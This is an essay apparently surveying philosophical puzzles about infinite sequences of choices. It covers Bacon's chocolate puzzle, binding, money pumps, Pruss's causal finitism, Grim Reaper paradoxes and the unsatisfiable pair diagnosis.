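Suppose that Alice, in the chocolate puzzle, binds herself at noon to choosing 1 at the rounds numbered by powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and 0 at all the others. Infinitely many rounds numbered by powers of 2 come before every round, so she has always chosen 1 already, and the rule always prescribes 0. She therefore earns a chocolate at every round except those numbered by powers of 2, missing only ten in the last 1,000 rounds.

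If she changed the 1 at round 8 to a 0, she would gain a chocolate in that round and lose none in the others, because every round would still have infinitely many 1s before it. The same is true of any other 1 in the plan. But if she changed all of them, she would choose 0 in every round and earn no chocolates, so like Eve she would end up worse off by making changes that are each beneficial on their own.

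No other plan is best either. She can improve any plan with infinitely many 1s by changing one of them to 0. If a plan has only finitely many 1s, she earns nothing before the first 1. She could do better with a single 1 one round earlier, followed by 0s, which would keep every chocolate she had and add another. If a plan has no 1s, she could earn something by adding one anywhere. So Alice can secure infinitely many chocolates by binding, but never all of them.

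Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of problem a "discontinuity at infinity". It arises when plausible principles seem to support each choice in a sequence, but the sequence converges to a limit worth much less than the value the choices approach. With Meacham's numbers, taking the first n pieces of the apple is worth 1 − 1/2^n to Eve, which approaches 1 as n grows, but taking every piece is worth −9.

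Alice's case has the same structure. Suppose the chocolate at round n is worth 1/2^n, so all of them together would be worth 1. Her plan with 1s at the powers of 2 is worth about 0.18. Changing the 1 at round 1 to a 0 raises this to about 0.68, also changing the 1 at round 2 raises it to about 0.93, and further changes bring it as close to 1 as we like. But the limit of these plans, choosing 0 at every round, is worth 0. The numbers only make this drop easier to see, since each change adds a chocolate without removing any, whatever the chocolates are worth.

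If Alice had started with the plan of choosing 0 at every round, she would now be back where she began, after an infinite series of improvements. Bartha and colleagues compare such cases to intransitive preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B and yet A to C. Philosophers often argue that these preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them with a money pump, a series of trades in which the agent pays at each step and ends up where she started. Alice could likewise pay a small fee for each change of plan and end up with her original plan and less money. Bartha and colleagues conclude that if no solution such as binding works, money pump arguments are invalid, because people with reasonable preferences can be exploited in the same way.

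Alice does not need to bind herself as reliably as Eve does. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that Eve's commitment must be extremely reliable. If she has even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece by mistake, and these chances are independent, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many pieces and be expelled. If Alice sometimes chooses 1 by mistake, she loses only the chocolate for that round, because her plan already contains infinitely many 1s.

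Without binding, Alice has a reason to depart from her plan at every power of 2, because she has already chosen 1 and choosing 0 now would earn her a chocolate. But she cannot act on this reason at every power of 2 while otherwise keeping to the plan, since she would then never have chosen 1 and so would never have had the reason. Eve, by contrast, can abandon her plan at every piece after the first million, each time for the same good reason.

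Meacham states his theory for decisions that have a first choice, but we can extend it to Alice by evaluating her plans from noon. The extended theory would permit her to choose 1 at the powers of 2 and 0 elsewhere, even if she cannot bind herself to that plan, if a plan with so few misses counts as good enough. On this view, rationality does not require her to follow the chocolate rule at every round, so the requirements on her no longer conflict. The drawback is that at round 8 she may rationally turn down a chocolate she wants, although taking it would not lose her any of the others.

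## Whether such sequences are possible

If nobody could have already made infinitely many choices, nobody could be in Alice's position, and her requirements would never conflict. PhilArchive lists only three works that cite Bacon's paper, so most arguments about whether her position is possible come from discussions of similar puzzles.

The philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda argues that nobody can complete any supertask. He claims that someone who does tasks one at a time can reach the point where none remain only from a point where one remains. Barrett and Arntzenius's agent always has infinitely many transactions left, so on this view the agent never reaches the end at which he has lost all his money. Gwiazda thinks anyone who rejects his premise about the last task is simply assuming that supertasks are possible.

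Alice satisfies this premise, because after round 3 she has two rounds left, then one, then none. Her difficulty is in starting, because she has made no choices at noon and infinitely many at any later time, so she has never made exactly one. To rule out her sequence, Gwiazda would need a matching premise about how sequences begin. Bacon remarks that backward supertasks are possible if forward ones are, and the two premises seem about equally plausible. But neither premise excludes Bacon's man with no first day, who at every time has already made infinitely many choices and never has to do infinitely many things in a finite time.

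### Causal finitism

Pruss's causal finitism rules out the man as well as Alice, since each of their choices depends on infinitely many earlier ones. He thinks the guessing strategies are mathematically sound but that nobody could carry them out. In *Coin guessing using past data, once again*, Pruss (2015) adds in reply to a reader that no one can use an irreducibly infinite amount of information about events that could have gone otherwise. In *betting on paradoxical sets*, Pruss (2015) similarly denies that any causal process could respond to whether a random point lies in certain paradoxical sets, so no bet on this could pay out.

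In *Guessing strategies and causal finitism*, Pruss (2015) uses a dice game to argue for the thesis. Someone has rolled a fair die every day of an infinite past and will stop in a year. Before each roll, you bet a dollar on whether it will be a six, knowing all the earlier results. If you always bet "no", you win five times in six and make about 67 cents a roll on average. If you use representatives instead, you lose only finitely often, so your long-run average is a dollar a roll. Pruss finds it obvious that always betting "no" is the best policy for someone who can't foresee the rolls, yet the other policy makes more money. He concludes that nobody could know the results of infinitely many past rolls.

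A commenter, IanS, called this "a puzzle, but not a contradiction". Representatives do better over a large enough number of bets for any given infinite sequence of rolls, while "no" does better for any given finite group of bets, averaged over the possible sequences. Pruss replied that infinitely many pleasures with finitely many pains are obviously better than infinitely many of both. That is true, but it doesn't make the two comparisons inconsistent. We already saw with Eve's apple that the best choice about each piece can make a bad policy for all of them. The dice case supports causal finitism only if we find that kind of mismatch intolerable.

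### Games that both players seem sure to win

When Pruss presented his simple coin-guessing rule as evidence for causal finitism, an anonymous commenter replied with a game between God and a human that goes on forever. In each round, God names heads or tails, and then the human does. God wins if they match infinitely often. Since he foresees every choice, he can name heads throughout if the human will choose heads infinitely often, and tails throughout otherwise. But the human can avoid ever matching by always naming the opposite of God's choice. This is close to Bacon's first puzzle reversed in time, with foreknowledge in place of memory. The commenter agreed that something was wrong with the game but doubted that God's knowledge was the problem.

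Pruss answered that God could know the human's choices but could not use this knowledge in deciding what to announce, because his announcement would then depend on infinitely many decisions. Pruss compared this to a game with only one round, in which God announces heads or tails and wins if you then choose the same. God seems sure to win because he foresees your choice, and you seem sure to win because you can contradict him. This conflict involves no infinity. It arises because God's announcement depends on what he foresees, which depends on your choice, which depends on his announcement. God can therefore foresee your choice but can't tell you what it will be.

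The same circle appears in the commenter's longer game, so that game gives us no special reason to attribute the problem to infinity. Bacon's game has no circle, because Alice's call depends on Bob's earlier calls, which depend on her still earlier ones, and so on into the past without returning to the call we started from.

Pruss then described a version without God. You guess coins by his simple rule, naming heads if there have been infinitely many heads and tails otherwise, while he makes each coin land opposite to your guess. Each player has a well-defined strategy, but they can't both follow their strategies throughout. This is Bacon's first puzzle with the simpler rule for Alice, except that it takes place over days instead of within an hour. Pruss wrote, "I am not sure what to make of this."

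IanS suggested merging the two strategies into one rule for placing coins, which requires heads if there have been only finitely many heads so far and tails otherwise. No infinite past fits this rule. If the sequence contained infinitely many heads, infinitely many would come before any given day, since only finitely many days follow it, so the rule would require tails every day. If the sequence contained only finitely many heads, the rule would require heads every day. IanS concluded that the set-up is mathematically impossible, "even leaving metaphysics aside".

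Pruss (2016), in *Coin placing algorithms*, returned to this rule and proved that some infinite past fits any rule that uses only finitely many earlier placements each day, so such a problem can arise only when a rule uses infinitely many. For each number n, consider the runs of heads and tails that the rule could produce over the last n days, starting from any past. Pruss takes the alphabetically first of these, reading backwards from the latest day. As n grows, the entry for each day eventually stops changing. The settled entries form an infinite sequence that obeys the rule every day, because each day's placement depends on only finitely many of them.

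For example, Alice, in the chocolate puzzle, could replace her memory with a card that shows whether she has ever chosen 1, and look only at the card. In one consistent history, the card has always read "yes", so she has always chosen 0. But then the card has always been wrong, because she has never chosen 1. To follow the real rule, she needs a record that reflects her whole past, and causal finitism rules that out even if the record is a single word.

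A commenter on the 2016 post pointed out that the rule "If no Heads have been placed, place Heads, else place Tails", which is Alice's chocolate rule, is just as paradoxical. Other readers thought that such examples weakened the case for causal finitism, because if a rule leads to a contradiction, that already explains why nobody has followed it forever, and we don't need a thesis about causes.

### Contradiction as the whole explanation

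Rayo gives this kind of answer to a puzzle he heard from the philosopher Josh Parsons. In MIT's *The Bomber's Paradox*, there are infinitely many bombs, numbered from 0, and bomb k is set to go off 1/2^k hours after eleven. Bomb 0 is due at noon, bomb 1 at half past eleven, bomb 2 at quarter past, and so on. When a bomb goes off, it instantly disables all the others, so each bomb goes off if and only if no bomb due earlier has.

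As in the chocolate puzzle, no bomb can go off. If one did, there would have been no earlier explosion, so the bomb due just before it should have gone off first. But if none goes off, nothing disabled any of them, so they all should have gone off.

Rayo accepts this proof and concludes that the set-up is logically impossible. If an infinite being tried to arrange the bombs, something would go wrong, but the story doesn't determine what. He compares her to someone who tries to make three objects such that A is lighter than B, B is lighter than C and C is lighter than A. That person might end up with objects of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, or might lose heart. Similarly, the infinite being might set some of the timers wrongly. Rayo admits that this answer feels unsatisfying at first. He thinks this is because any finite number of bombs can work as described, so the conditions look compatible until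 we go through the proof. He gives the paradox a grade of 6.

Philosophers call stories like this Benardete paradoxes, after José Benardete, who described several in 1964. The most widely discussed version has infinitely many Grim Reapers, each of whom kills Fred at an appointed time if no earlier Reaper has killed him. Nicholas Shackel argued in 2005 that the stories all combine the same two conditions, which Schmid and Malpass, in *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis*, state roughly as follows:

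- A. An ordered set has no first member.
- B. For every member x, a certain thing happens at x if and only if it happens nowhere before x.

No set can meet both conditions. According to the unsatisfiable pair diagnosis, nothing more needs explaining, and it doesn't follow that condition A is impossible on its own.

Schmid and Malpass prefer this diagnosis because causal finitism has serious drawbacks. When an object falls, for instance, its position at each earlier moment plausibly helps to cause its present one. If time is continuous, there are infinitely many such moments, so a causal finitist has to treat time as discrete or give a different account of the fall. Causal finitism also makes it hard to maintain that the past is infinite. And it doesn't resolve every Benardete paradox. We can imagine Reapers who don't respond to one another but whose actions happen to match condition B. That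 story is just as contradictory, though no Reaper has infinitely many causes. Schmid had earlier defended causal finitism as the best solution to a group of related paradoxes, in *A Step‑by‑Step Argument for Causal Finitism* (2021).

The main objection to the diagnosis is that logic alone doesn't physically prevent anyone from acting. In his book *Infinity, causation, and paradox* (2018), Pruss imagines infinitely many tinkerers who each freely set the dial that fixes one Reaper's appointed time. Some combinations of settings produce no paradox. But each tinkerer could choose the setting required for the paradox, whatever the others do, so it seems that they could all do so. Pruss argues that if they can't, some strange force must be preventing them.

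Schmid and Malpass reply with the seven bridges of Königsberg. Euler proved that nobody can cross all seven in a single walk without crossing one of them twice. A walker called Bridget who tries will fail, perhaps because she gets bored or slips, but no force ensures that she fails. Suppose that seven demons, one for each bridge, each toss a coin. If a demon's coin lands heads, he makes sure that Bridget crosses his bridge exactly once, and otherwise he does nothing. The demons can follow these rules for 127 of the 128 combinations of heads and tails, but not for seven heads. By Pruss's reasoning, seven heads must be possible too, since each coin could land heads independently of the others. We can deny that all seven coins could land heads while the demons keep to their rules, or deny that tosses under such rules are really independent, and either answer works equally well for the tinkerers.

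Robert Koons supports the finitist side with a patchwork principle. If several regions of space and time are each possible, and there is room for them all, then a world containing exact copies of them side by side is possible too. A single Reaper is possible, so an infinite past could contain a sequence of Reapers with no first member, which would produce the paradox. Koons infers that an infinite past is impossible. Schmid and Malpass answer that such principles need exceptions anyway. Many causal finitists use their thesis to argue for God's existence, but without exceptions, copies of regions full of suffering would make up a possible world that God could not allow. An exception for self-contradictory arrangements seems at least as reasonable.

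Graham Oppy raised a separate difficulty in 2024. He starts from light bulbs whose states depend on those of other bulbs, and asks whether things that do what they are disposed to do in their original setting could fail to do it in the patched-together one. If they could, all the Reapers might be present and still disposed to kill, but some might fail to act on that disposition. Copying the Reapers would then produce no contradiction.

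In the 2015 discussion, a commenter suggested that events with probability 0 can never have happened. An infinite past in which a fair coin landed heads only finitely often would then be impossible. The commenter still found it surprising that a policy could guarantee infinitely many correct guesses, but thought this impossibility would explain it. Pruss's best reply was that other solutions were unlikely to deal with as many paradoxes as causal finitism does. He also suspected that many truths, such as the exact values of the constants of nature, had a prior probability of 0. The commenter's proposal doesn't help with Bob's case, because his calls aren't random.

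The breadth of causal finitism matters most for stories that involve no contradiction. Using representatives to guess dice rolls is strange but consistent, so the diagnosis of an unsatisfiable pair doesn't apply to it. That diagnosis does apply to Reapers whose actions match by chance, a case causal finitism doesn't cover.

Pruss (2025), in *Classical mereology and causal regresses*, argues against infinite causal regresses without using a contradictory story. He supposes that one thing is caused by a second, the second by a third, and so on without end. We can treat the even-numbered items as a single scattered object and the odd-numbered ones as another. Every even item is caused by an odd one and vice versa, so each object is caused by a part of the other. Pruss assumes that this can't happen between objects that don't overlap, and concludes that the regress is impossible. If he is right,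 Alice can't have an infinite past in which each choice helps to cause the next, whatever rule she follows. But someone who accepts infinite regresses can reject the assumption, since no item causes itself and every cause still comes before its effect.

### Alice's lapses

The bomb story is contradictory because it stipulates that every bomb works, whereas Bacon's chocolate story leaves open whether Alice follows her rule. She can choose any sequence of 1s and 0s without contradiction. Her rounds meet Shackel's condition A, and following the rule throughout would meet condition B. Since the two conditions are inconsistent, she cannot follow the rule in every round, but they rule out nothing else. The guessing game needs a different proof, such as IanS's, but its players can also make any calls they like.

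Rayo can therefore dismiss the bomb case by denying that anyone could set up the bombs. But the contradiction gives him no reason to deny that Alice could play, so Bacon's question about what rationality requires of her remains.

A causal finitist can dismiss that question, but Bacon's puzzles give him little extra evidence for his thesis. He would have to argue that if Alice could play at all, she could comply in all the rounds together, because she could comply in each one separately. The same inference failed for the demons and their coins, and it fails for two people who call 1 or 0 at the same moment, one hoping to match and the other to differ. Each could have succeeded given what the other called, but they could not both have succeeded. Causal finitism also would not justify agglomeration in general, since the conflicting requirements to name ever larger numbers concern only a single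 choice.

Alice's failures are even stranger than Bridget's. If nothing else stops Bridget, she eventually reaches a piece of land with no unused bridge leading from it. Alice, by contrast, knows in every round which digit earns the chocolate and can choose it, yet she must choose the other one infinitely often.

Ordinary mistakes are enough to explain this. Suppose that at each round Alice has a one in a thousand chance of choosing the wrong digit, independently of the other rounds, and otherwise follows the rule. With probability 1, she makes infinitely many mistakes before any given round. If she has already chosen 1 infinitely often, the rule always prescribes 0, so each mistake is a 1, and these mistakes account for the 1s in the story. She misses about one chocolate in a thousand. The probability that she began with an endless run of 0s is 0, because every one of those 0s would have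 been a mistake.

The chance of a mistake can be as small as we like. Alice becomes like the bombs, and her story becomes contradictory, only if we make her certain to comply every time. This fits Bacon's view that an ideally rational agent cannot be in her situation, although an ordinary person can.

The same holds for the guessing game with Alice's simpler rule. If only Bob makes occasional mistakes, Alice calls 1 in every round, Bob calls 0 except when he makes a mistake, and Alice wins. If only Alice makes occasional mistakes, Bob contradicts her in every round and wins.

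On this account, Alice could have complied at any given round where she lapsed. Changing any one of her mistaken 1s to a 0 gives another consistent course of play, with one more chocolate and no other changes. But she could not have corrected them all. She could therefore have met each requirement in Bacon's argument individually, so the principle that rationality never requires the impossible gives no reason to reject any particular one.
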